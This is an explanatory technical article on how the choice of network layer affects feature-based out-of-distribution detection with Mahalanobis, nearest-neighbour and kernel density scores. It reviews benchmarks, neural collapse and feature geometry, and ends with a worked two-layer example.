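# How the choice of network layer affects out-of-distribution detection with Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and kernel density scores

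## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's internal features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model comes from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). The task matters because a neural network produces an output for any input it receives. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign a photograph of something else to one of those ten classes, often with high confidence.

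The consequences of unfamiliar inputs depend on the setting. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) cites diagnostic models that fail when the scanner differs or an unfamiliar instrument is in view, and factory inspection systems that classify foreign material as food. In *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2020), a network outlines brain structures well on T1-weighted MRI scans but poorly on T2-weighted scans of the same patient. A detector can flag such inputs so that a person can review them before anyone acts on the output.

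Many detectors are "post-hoc", meaning they use an existing network without changing its weights. Some use only the network's final output, such as the probability of the predicted class. Others use its internal features, the numbers it computes between input and output, on the assumption that the features of an unfamiliar input will lie far from those of the training data or in a region with few training examples. Anyone building a feature-based detector has to choose which layer or layers to take the features from.

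### From a layer to a decision

A feature-based detector takes five steps to build and run:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network.
2. Run the training inputs through the network and reduce the layer's output to one list of numbers per input, its feature vector.
3. Fit statistics to those vectors, such as class averages, or simply store the vectors.
4. For a new input, compute the feature vector at the same layer and score how far it lies from the training data, or how sparse its surroundings are.
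5. Compare the score with a threshold and flag the input as OOD if the score is too high.

The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Setting it requires no OOD examples, an advantage that *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) stresses. It does require ID inputs held out from training, because training points tend to score as unusually familiar.

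"Layer" can mean a module, a block or a stage, so "layer 4" can be a different place in the network from one paper to the next. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the output at any depth is a stack of feature maps, one per channel, each a grid of $H \times W$ positions. A module is a single operation, such as a convolution, a normalisation or a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero). A block is a short sequence of modules that repeats through the network, and a stage is a run of blocks that share one grid size. ResNet-18, a small and widely used convolutional network, has eight blocks in four stages. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, read features after every module and count more than fifty modules in their ResNet-18.

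A transformer splits its input into tokens (patches of an image or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of similar blocks. Each block combines information across tokens and outputs one vector per token. *TrustMix* (2026), for example, takes features after every block and after the final normalisation layer.

Pooling turns these outputs into one vector. For a convolutional layer $\ell$ with feature maps $F_\ell(x)$, the common choice is the average over positions:

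$$z_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} F_\ell(x)_{h,w}$$

The result has one number per channel. For a transformer, Krumpl and colleagues average over the tokens in the same way. Another option is to use only the class token, an extra token whose final state feeds the classifier in many vision transformers. The class token is the same for every image before the first block, so it gains information about the image only as it passes through the blocks.

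Averaging each feature map over its positions makes the statistics manageable. For a standard-sized image, the last stage of a ResNet-18 produces 512 maps of $7 \times 7$ positions, or 25,088 numbers, and averaging reduces these to 512. It also discards location and weakens local signals. A response at only one of the 49 positions keeps about 2% of its size in the average.

### Three scores

The formulas below leave out the layer index, since each applies at any layer. In all three, a higher score means a more anomalous input. Many papers flip the sign, which only reverses the direction of the threshold.

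#### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, in units of the cloud's own spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made it into an OOD score for neural networks. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of training input $i$, $y_i$ its class, $N_c$ the number of training inputs in class $c$ and $N$ the total. The builder computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

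$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(z(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to departures from the mean along directions in which the training features vary less. Suppose the features have variance 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, with no correlation between the two. A step of 2 away from the mean adds $4/4 = 1$ to the score in the first direction and $4/0.25 = 16$ in the second.

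The formula assumes a Gaussian model in which each class forms an ellipsoidal cloud and all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead give each class its own covariance $\Sigma_c$, which fits more shapes but needs far more data. With 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the class has 512 or fewer training inputs.

Even a shared covariance can be unstable. *MM++* (Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard remedy, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces $\Sigma$ by $(1-\gamma)\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{D}I$. Here $D$ is the number of features, $I$ the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ a weight between 0 and 1 that a formula derives from the ID data. This pulls all the variances towards their average. In the *MM++* detector, which joins the features of two layers, shrinkage raised one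 AUROC (a measure of detection accuracy explained below) to 84.35%, from 76.09% with a cruder inverse. Papers seldom include this numerical detail in their main comparisons, although its effect here was large.

Sun and colleagues tested whether their networks' features were Gaussian and rejected this for every class. With large samples, such a test rejects normality even when the departure from it is harmless, so the size of the departure is more informative. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, measured it on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In SwinV2-B, a transformer on which the Mahalanobis score works badly, the lengths of the feature vectors vary far more than a Gaussian model allows, both within and between classes. Inputs with short vectors get low anomaly scores whether they are ID or OOD, so the score misses many OOD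 inputs.

Mahalanobis++ is a variant of the Mahalanobis score that divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the means and the covariance. With this change, SwinV2-B wrongly accepted 31.3% of the images in NINCO, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, down from 58.2%. Normalisation did not improve detection for a vision transformer whose vector lengths were already well behaved.

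#### k-nearest neighbours

The kNN score of Sun and colleagues needs no means or covariance. The detector stores the training vectors, each scaled to length 1, and measures the distance from the new input to the $k$-th closest of them:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert \hat z(x) - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert_2}$$

Here $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training vector. A large distance means that few training vectors are nearby. In an ablation on ImageNet, normalisation cut the share of wrongly accepted OOD inputs by 61.05 percentage points. Before normalisation, ID inputs tended to have longer vectors than OOD inputs, and long vectors are far apart even when they point in similar directions.

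Sun and colleagues considered ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes), 200 for CIFAR-100 (the same number in a hundred classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. The detector can store fewer training images if $k$ is also reduced. With a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and $k = 10$, it performed about as well as with all of them.

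*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) places kNN and Mahalanobis at opposite extremes in how much global structure they impose on the data. A kNN detector can follow curved or broken-up clouds of points that no ellipsoid fits, but it still makes assumptions. Euclidean distance gives every direction the same weight, so it doesn't magnify the small departure that Mahalanobis distance magnifies sixteenfold. A single threshold also applies to every region, so members of a naturally spread-out class will look more anomalous than members of a tight one.

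#### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps to estimate how densely the training data fill each region. With the squared-exponential bump that Erdil and colleagues use, and up to a constant factor, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

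and the anomaly score is $-\hat p(x)$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of the bumps. A training point at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001 when $\sigma = 1$, 0.37 when $\sigma = 3$ and 0.99 when $\sigma = 30$. If the bandwidth is too small, even new ID inputs seem to lie in empty space; if it is too large, the estimate is nearly flat and the differences vanish.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ also affects how KDE ranks inputs. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the closest training point dominates the sum, and KDE ranks inputs as a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ would. As $\sigma$ grows very large, the ranking approaches one based on distance from the overall training mean, ignoring classes and clusters. KDE results with different bandwidths can therefore differ as much as results from two different methods. Erdil and colleagues derive the bandwidth from nearest-neighbour distances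 in the training data, and choose the number of neighbours using slightly altered training images in place of OOD data.

KDE assumes only that density varies smoothly at the scale of the bandwidth, not that the distribution has a particular shape. However, it works poorly in high dimensions. When Bishop applied KDE to this problem in 1994, as Erdil and colleagues recount, his inputs had 12 dimensions, whereas a feature vector today has hundreds or thousands. In such spaces the training points are thinly scattered and often lie at similar distances from a new input, which makes the density hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a separate one-dimensional density for each channel.

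### AUROC, FPR95 and the difficulty of the test

To see how researchers measure a detector, suppose 20 ID inputs receive the whole numbers from 1 to 20 as anomaly scores, and five OOD inputs receive 10.5, 16.5, 18.5, 24 and 31.

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. Here there are $20 \times 5 = 100$ pairs. The OOD input with score 10.5 is more anomalous than 10 of the ID inputs, and the others are more anomalous than 16, 18, 20 and 20. The OOD input is therefore more anomalous in 84 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Random guessing gives 50%, and separating the two groups completely gives 100%.

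FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With a threshold of 19.5, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs and three of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 60%.

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, while FPR95 depends on one. If the OOD scores 16.5 and 18.5 both rose to 19.6, the AUROC would rise only from 84% to 88%, but the FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%. Detectors can also rank differently on the two measures. In tests by Hossain and colleagues with Places365, a set of scene photographs, Mahalanobis++ had a better AUROC than kNN (85.75% against 85.15%) but a worse FPR95 (64.11% against 61.54%).

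Either number also depends on which OOD data the researchers picked. Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD data hardly resemble them at all. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, separate the two by how much the images differ in meaning from the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they count random noise and photographs of house numbers as far-OOD. Their density-based detector reached an AUROC of 96.06% on the house numbers and 85.93% on CIFAR-100, which is much more similar to CIFAR-10.

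There is no standard boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues count NINCO as near-OOD for ImageNet, while Hossain and colleagues count it as far-OOD. Hossain and colleagues also count blurred or otherwise corrupted images from ImageNet's own classes as near-OOD, although the formal definition that Krumpl and colleagues adopt requires OOD inputs to belong to unseen classes. Near-OOD averages are therefore safe to compare only within one benchmark.

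### How the penultimate layer became the default

Most feature-based detectors use the output of the penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer before the final classification layer. This practice goes back to Lee and colleagues. It was already known that if the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the features takes exactly the form that a standard (softmax) classification layer computes. Lee and colleagues reasoned that since trained networks end in such a layer, the features that feed it might be Gaussian too.

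The inference is a conjecture, as they acknowledge with "might", because features with other distributions can feed the same kind of classification layer. They supported it by showing that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean gave about the same accuracy as the network's own classifier. Still, the argument is specific to the penultimate layer only because that layer feeds directly into the softmax.

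Lee and colleagues also computed the score at earlier blocks of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where it often separated OOD images better than at the final features. Their full method took a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. Later researchers mostly applied the same formula to the final features alone, a shift that Müller and Hein note in their review of the field. *MahaVar* (2026) still defines the Mahalanobis detector on penultimate features.

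Sun and colleagues made the penultimate layer the default for kNN, following the convention of an earlier Mahalanobis-based method. They tested this choice on a network trained with contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and adds a small extra network, the projection head, after the penultimate layer. Using the 2,048 penultimate features gave a lower FPR95 on every OOD set than using the projection head's 128 outputs. They suggest this is likely because the larger vector preserves more information.

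This test compares two readouts at the very top of the network, so it shows only that one should not go above the penultimate layer. Later work sometimes cites it as support for the penultimate layer in general, but the comparison doesn't include any lower layers.

### How kNN and Mahalanobis rank now

In 2022, kNN looked like the stronger score. Sun and colleagues found that it performed better on average on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on all four OOD sets with a vision transformer. Newer results favour it less consistently. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent.

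| Study | Training data | Network | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 29.15 | 37.94 | not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 54.68 | 87.43 | not tested |
| Müller and Hein | ImageNet | mean of 44 networks | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| Müller and Hein | CIFAR-100 | mean of 8 networks | 50.86 | 52.52 | 44.13 |
| Hossain and colleagues | ImageNet | vision transformer | 48.77 | 56.45 | 46.94 |
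| Hossain and colleagues | long-tailed ImageNet | vision transformer | 91.91 | 69.95 | 59.71 |

In the 2022 CIFAR-10 results, Mahalanobis beat kNN on three of the five OOD sets but had the worse average because it did very poorly on the other two. The ImageNet result depends on the particular network. Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-50, and plain Mahalanobis did better, with an FPR95 of 49.5% against 67.8% for kNN. Different weights and partly different OOD sets were enough to reverse the order, even though both networks have the same architecture.

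Normalisation also complicates these comparisons. The kNN score by definition uses vectors of length 1 and the plain Mahalanobis score does not, so kNN may do better because of the scaling rather than because it doesn't assume Gaussian features. When both methods use normalised features, Mahalanobis++ has the better average in every row that includes it. The margin is sometimes small, and on one of the eight CIFAR-100 networks kNN was better by 0.07 points.

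The long-tailed row comes from a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many training images and others very few. On this version, kNN had an AUROC of 53.3%, barely above chance, while plain Mahalanobis had 77.38%. kNN may have done poorly because a rare class has too few members to supply $k$ neighbours, so its ID inputs look isolated. However, Hossain and colleagues used different OOD sets for the two versions of ImageNet, so the drop between the rows is not due to class imbalance alone.

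*COMBOOD* (2026), by contrast, reports that nearest-neighbour distance on penultimate features beats Mahalanobis distance for both near- and far-OOD data. On balance, Mahalanobis with normalised features has the best record at the penultimate layer, while whether kNN or plain Mahalanobis does better depends on the network and the data.

### What a different layer can change

Nothing in the three formulas ties them to the penultimate layer, and moving a detector to another layer can have three separate effects.

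One effect of layer choice is on the accuracy of a single detector. Researchers measure this with a layer sweep, in which they run the same detector at many layers and report the AUROC or FPR95 at each.

The choice of layer can also affect which detector performs best, though the ranking can stay the same even when accuracy changes a lot. Suppose Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 70% at the last layer and 85% at a middle layer. If kNN goes from 75% to 90%, it scores higher at both layers. If kNN stays at 75%, it scores higher at the last layer but lower at the middle one. Only testing both detectors across layers, on the same network and the same OOD data, can show whether the ranking changes.

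Finally, changing the layer can change which inputs the detector flags, even when the overall error rate stays the same. For example, a detector might wrongly accept 30 of 100 OOD images at an early layer and 30 at a late one, giving an FPR95 of 30% at both. If these are the same 30 images, using both layers catches no more of them. But if the two groups don't overlap, a system that flags an input whenever either layer does would catch all 100, though it could also reject up to 10% of ID inputs instead of 5%.

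## Why depth should matter: theory and a worked example

The choice of layer affects a detector's result only through the feature vectors, and some changes to them make no difference. Suppose a later layer only rotated an earlier layer's features and stretched them in certain directions. The Mahalanobis score would be the same at both layers, because the covariance matrix would change with the features, and its inverse would cancel the stretching. The kNN score would change, since a stretched direction counts for more in Euclidean distance. KDE is even more sensitive, because doubling every feature can change its ranking of inputs unless the bandwidth doubles too.

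Trained networks do much more than rotate and stretch features, and five of the other things they do could make a detector better or worse at a given depth. Some of these effects on the features have been proved and others measured, but their influence on OOD detection is often still a conjecture.

### Later layers discard details the task does not need

In most networks, each block computes its output from the previous block's output alone, so two inputs with identical outputs at one block have identical outputs at every later block. This is true of a block's full output, but not necessarily of the pooled vector that a detector usually receives. For example, two images might contain the same edges in different arrangements. Their averages could be the same at an early layer but differ at a later layer that responds to the arrangement. The pooled vector can therefore gain information with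 depth as well as lose it.

We have to measure which distinctions a network loses, because training neither rewards a classifier for keeping details such as scanner noise nor forces it to delete them. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) applied principal component analysis to the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. This method finds the directions in which the data vary most and sorts them by variance. A simple classifier using only the first nine directions reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With the other 503 it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

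The pattern was the opposite for OOD detection. With photographs of house numbers as OOD data, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.92% on all directions, 94.05% on the 503 low-variance ones and 88.09% on the first nine. A version that ignored the class labels and measured distance from the overall mean also reached 93.92%. So the penultimate layer kept much information that the classifier hardly used, and that information contained most of the OOD signal. This result also undercuts Lee and colleagues' original rationale that the score is a by-product of classification. However, the comparison covers only one network and one fairly easy OOD set.

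In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found something similar in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Its FPR95 was lowest when they used only the lower-variance half of the directions. But some of their models needed nearly all the directions, and others came close to their best results with only a few.

If a layer erases a distinction completely, all three scores fail. If it only shrinks the distinction into a low-variance direction, Mahalanobis distance magnifies it again, while kNN and KDE give it no extra weight. This shrinking should therefore hurt kNN and KDE more at late layers. Kamoi and Kobayashi didn't test either score, but their result for plain Euclidean distance from the mean, which reached only 89.33%, is consistent with this prediction.

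### Classes contract into tight clusters

As a classifier trains, the features of each class tend to bunch together. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the end state of this process in 2020 and named it neural collapse. It has four properties at the penultimate layer:

- The variation within each class shrinks towards zero.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out as widely as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so ten classes end up about 96 degrees apart.
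- The weights that the final layer uses for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

A common measure of the first property is the ratio

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)}$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes (the same matrix that the Mahalanobis score inverts) and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means. A lower value means stronger collapse.

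The best theoretical result comes from *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025). The paper proves that in sufficiently deep networks with a penalty on large weights, every solution with the lowest possible training loss is approximately collapsed, and the approximation improves as the number of blocks grows. The theorem assumes balanced classes, and its ResNets use fully connected layers instead of the convolutions in a ResNet-18. It describes only training inputs at the last layer and doesn't guarantee that ordinary training finds such a solution. "Depth" here means the total number of blocks, so the theorem doesn't compare an early layer with a late one in the same network.

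Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, made that comparison by training three kinds of network on five image datasets and measuring collapse after each layer. Variation within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening up to the last layer. On CIFAR-100, however, training produced no clear fall in variation within classes. All these measurements used training images. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also reports collapse in the intermediate layers of small networks, with estimates from test images. If most of the tightening happens early, a middle layer may have clusters nearly as tight as the penultimate layer's, and collapse alone gives little reason to prefer the later one.

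Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps OOD detection. The argument in favour is that unfamiliar inputs stand out more clearly against tight clusters. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) builds on earlier observations that ID features cluster while OOD features fall outside the clusters, and suggests that this pattern reflects a trend towards collapse. *MahaVar* notes that the trend appears well before collapse is complete, so the pattern doesn't require complete collapse.

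Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, provide the most direct evidence. Across the layers of VGG17, a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, stronger collapse correlated with better OOD detection (0.77). They then built networks in which one part resists collapse and an extra two-layer head with fixed weights promotes it. In their VGG17, NC1 was 2.175 before the head and 0.393 after it, and FPR95 fell from 87.62% to 65.10%.

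Their other results make it hard to attribute the difference in detection to collapse alone. An unmodified VGG17 had an NC1 of 0.766, so its features were much more collapsed than those before the head, but its FPR95 was worse, at 94.92%. Replacing the two-layer head with a single layer left NC1 almost unchanged at 0.375, but the FPR95 rose to 87.37%. Harun and colleagues also used the energy score, which depends on the network's class outputs, so the correlation they found may not apply to distances between features.

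*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) takes the opposite view, that features close to collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate. It cites a 2023 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus in support, but Harun and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that collapse helps, and Müller and Hein also describe it that way. The study is therefore weak support for the pessimistic view, though the view does have a plausible mechanism. If an unfamiliar object has the few features the network uses to recognise a class, the network may place it inside that class's tight cluster, where all three scores would miss it.

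Collapse also means that KDE needs a new bandwidth at each layer, because one that suits the broad clusters of an early layer will be far too wide for the narrow clusters of a later one. The kNN score has no bandwidth to set, and Mahalanobis distance adjusts for cluster width through its covariance estimate.

### Dimension and rank change, which can make the covariance unstable

In a ResNet-18, the number of channels grows from 64 in the first stage to 512 in the last. The shared covariance matrix therefore has about 63 times as many distinct entries at the last stage, and the builder has to estimate them from the same training set. With $N$ training inputs in $C$ classes, the matrix's rank (the number of independent directions in which it records any variation) is at most $N - C$. For 300 scans in two classes, the limit is 298, so the matrix can be invertible with 64 features but not with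 512. Most vision transformers have the same number of features after every block, so the feature count gives no reason to prefer one of their layers over another.

Even with plenty of data, the features may effectively occupy fewer dimensions than there are features. Ten class means span at most nine dimensions. Kamoi and Kobayashi's classifier also needed nine for full accuracy, although they chose that number arbitrarily. As variation within classes shrinks, the variance in many other directions falls close to zero. Harun and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower rank in collapsed layers, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes an especially severe loss of rank in networks trained on a single domain.

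The Mahalanobis score divides by these small variances, so small errors in estimating them matter. If a direction has a true variance of 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.00005, its contribution to the score doubles. Dropping such directions would avoid the problem, but in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network they contained most of the OOD signal. Shrinkage is a compromise that keeps these directions but gives them less weight by raising the smallest variance estimates.

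Neither kNN nor KDE inverts a matrix, so neither has this weakness. A low effective rank may even help KDE, because density is easier to estimate in fewer dimensions. With too few inputs, the covariance cannot be inverted, and researchers have measured the loss of rank in collapsed layers. Instability may explain why Mahalanobis does badly at a particular layer, but this is only a conjecture. Rank, collapse and the loss of detail tend to change together, so their effects are hard to separate.

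### Averaging over positions dilutes small artefacts

*Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026) gives a short derivation of this dilution for defects in industrial products. If $m$ of $N$ positions are anomalous, with an average score of $\mu_1$ against $\mu_0$ elsewhere, the expected average is

$$\frac{N-m}{N}\,\mu_0 + \frac{m}{N}\,\mu_1$$

As $N$ grows and $m$ stays fixed, this approaches $\mu_0$ and the defect disappears. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, reaches a similar conclusion for defects that affect the squares of the features. If positions depend only weakly on each other, averaging over $K$ of them reduces the defect's signature by a factor of $K$.

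Early layers have maps with more positions, but this alone doesn't show that pooling harms them most, because an artefact also covers more positions there. For a standard image of $224 \times 224$ pixels, the first stage of a ResNet-18 has $56 \times 56 = 3{,}136$ positions and the last has 49. An artefact of $16 \times 16$ pixels covers 16 positions at the first stage, or 0.5% of the map, but can cover one position at the last, or 2%. By this count, averaging dilutes the artefact more at the first stage.

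However, averaging also smooths out ordinary variation, and a detector depends on the size of a change relative to that variation. If positions vary independently, averaging shrinks the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, which is 56 at the first stage and 7 at the last. Relative to this spread, the artefact keeps $16/56$, or 29%, of its single-position strength at the first stage and $1/7$, or 14%, at the last, so the early layer does better under this assumption. Neighbouring positions in real images are far from independent, so the true result will lie somewhere between the two calculations. Averaging certainly dilutes the artefact, but this doesn't determine which layer is best, because much also depends on how strongly each layer responds to the artefact.

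The loss comes from averaging rather than depth. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applied the final classification layer of three ImageNet networks to each position separately. The resulting maps roughly located several objects in one image, even though each network averages all positions to make its single prediction. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the strongest activations in each feature map give a better OOD signal than the mean, and adds such statistics to the pooled vector.

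Taking the maximum score over positions makes a defect harder to detect as the number of positions grows, because the highest score among normal positions also rises. For independent standard normal scores, it rises from about 2.2 with 49 positions to about 3.5 with 3,136, so a defect needs a higher score to stand out. *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* is therefore too optimistic in recommending the maximum on the grounds that it preserves a defect however large the background is.

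All three scores lose signal when they use the averaged vector. Mahalanobis distance can recover part of that signal if the artefact affects channels that vary little across the training images.

### Vector lengths and the shape of the distribution vary

Under the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score, feature vectors in high dimensions should have nearly constant length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the length is about 32 and typically varies by less than 1. Müller and Hein prove a general version of this result. The feature vectors in SwinV2-B have uneven lengths, which contradicts the Gaussian model. Its features also have heavier tails than a Gaussian along the directions Müller and Hein plotted.

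They also measured how far the spread of each class departs from the shared covariance, where 0 means perfect agreement. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and a vision transformer with well-behaved features scored 0.05. Mahalanobis++, which first normalises every vector to length 1, lowered SwinV2-B's score to 0.12. Normalisation also spread the detector's mistakes across more classes, with the ID images it wrongly rejected coming from 634 of the 1,000 classes before and 728 after.

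The plain Mahalanobis score tends to accept short vectors, which explains why it can fail to reject all-black or single-colour images. These should be easy to reject, but they produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. On 17 sets of simple synthetic images, plain Mahalanobis wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 sets with SwinV2-B and in 14 sets with a CLIP vision transformer. Mahalanobis++ wrongly accepted less than 10% on every set with both networks. Normalisation made the average FPR95 slightly worse on only three of the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested.

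#### How much to normalise

Janiak and colleagues treat the amount of normalisation as something to adjust. They replace each feature vector $z$ by

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the plain Mahalanobis score and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them, and negative values exaggerate them. The best value varied widely between models and OOD sets.

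Over 15 vision transformers and five OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 41.5% for the plain score and 39.2% for Mahalanobis++, although Mahalanobis++ did worse on four of the models. Choosing the best $\beta$ with the OOD test data gave 35.8%, but a deployed system couldn't do this. Janiak and colleagues therefore trained a regression model to predict $\beta$ from the geometry of the ID features, and reached 37.5%. This model needs no examples from the OOD set under test, but it is trained on the other OOD sets. It explained only a quarter of the variation in the best $\beta$.

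The same study asked which geometric properties predict good detection. The strongest predictor it reports combines two of them. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy around a typical point. With $r_j$ the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, it is

$$\mathrm{LID}_k(z) = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\big(r_k(z)/r_j(z)\big)}$$

The other is the slope of the log within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep negative slope means that most variation within classes occurs in a few directions. Across models, the product of the two had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score, and detection was best when the product was close to zero.

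Janiak and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which classes need to be tighter when the data occupy fewer local dimensions. This explanation doesn't quite fit the measure. In their account, low-dimensional data need a steep slope, but at a fixed dimensionality, a steeper slope moves the product further from zero, which should mean worse detection. They also chose this product after finding single properties inadequate, so the correlation could well be weaker on new models.

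Müller and Hein, and Janiak and colleagues, compared different networks at the final features. Vector lengths, dimensionality and variance slopes probably also differ between the layers of one network and may affect detection there too, but these experiments don't test that. If they do, the plain Mahalanobis score could suffer most, because it assumes the feature distribution has a particular shape. Scaling vectors to length 1 protects kNN from differences in length, but KDE on raw features has no such protection.

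### A worked example with two layers and two inputs

A small example shows how these mechanisms can make the choice of layer interact with the choice of detector. Suppose a network has six training inputs from one class and a single feature at each of two layers:

- Early layer: −2.1, −2.0, −1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1
- Late layer: −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2

The early layer separates the class into two groups, perhaps photographs taken by day and by night. The late layer merges them because the task doesn't require the distinction. Of two OOD inputs, A lies at 0 in the early layer and 0.9 in the late layer, while B lies at 6 in the early layer and 0.05 in the late layer.

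Each detector flags an input that scores as more anomalous than every training point. The Mahalanobis score uses the single class mean, which is 0 at both layers, and a variance of 4.007 at the early layer and 0.0167 at the late one. The nearest-neighbour score uses $k = 1$ and skips the scaling to length 1, because that would reduce a single number to its sign. KDE uses the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to a training point and the bandwidth $h$ is 0.5 at the early layer and 0.1 at the late one. The nearest-neighbour and KDE scores compare each training point only with the others, since it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour.

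| Layer | Score | Most extreme training value | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1.10 | 0 (missed) | 8.98 (flagged) |
| Early | Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.1 | 1.9 (flagged) | 3.9 (flagged) |
| Early | KDE density (low is anomalous) | 0.38 | 0.0004 (flagged) | almost 0 (flagged) |
| Late | Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.4 | 48.6 (flagged) | 0.15 (missed) |
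| Late | Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.1 | 0.7 (flagged) | 0.05 (missed) |
| Late | KDE density (low is anomalous) | 0.18 | almost 0 (flagged) | 0.56 (missed) |

At the early layer, Mahalanobis misses A because A sits exactly at the mean, in the gap between the two groups. The other two scores flag it because no training point is nearby. At the late layer, all three scores flag A, which is far from the merged cluster. They all miss B, which is inside the cluster, and no other detector could detect B at that layer either.

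We would conclude that the three detectors are equivalent if we tested only the late layer, and that Mahalanobis is worse if we tested only the early layer. Mahalanobis catches one input at each layer, but not the same one. Flagging an input when either layer flags it would catch both.

The advantage of kNN and KDE at the early layer also depends on their settings. With $k = 3$, kNN misses A because A's third-nearest training point is 2.0 away, while every training input's is at least 3.8 away. Each group has only three members, so a training input's third neighbour is always in the other group. KDE also misses A if the bandwidth is 2, since the bumps from the two groups overlap in the middle. Mahalanobis would catch A if the two groups were separate classes with their own means, because A's squared distance would be 600, compared with a training maximum of 1.5.

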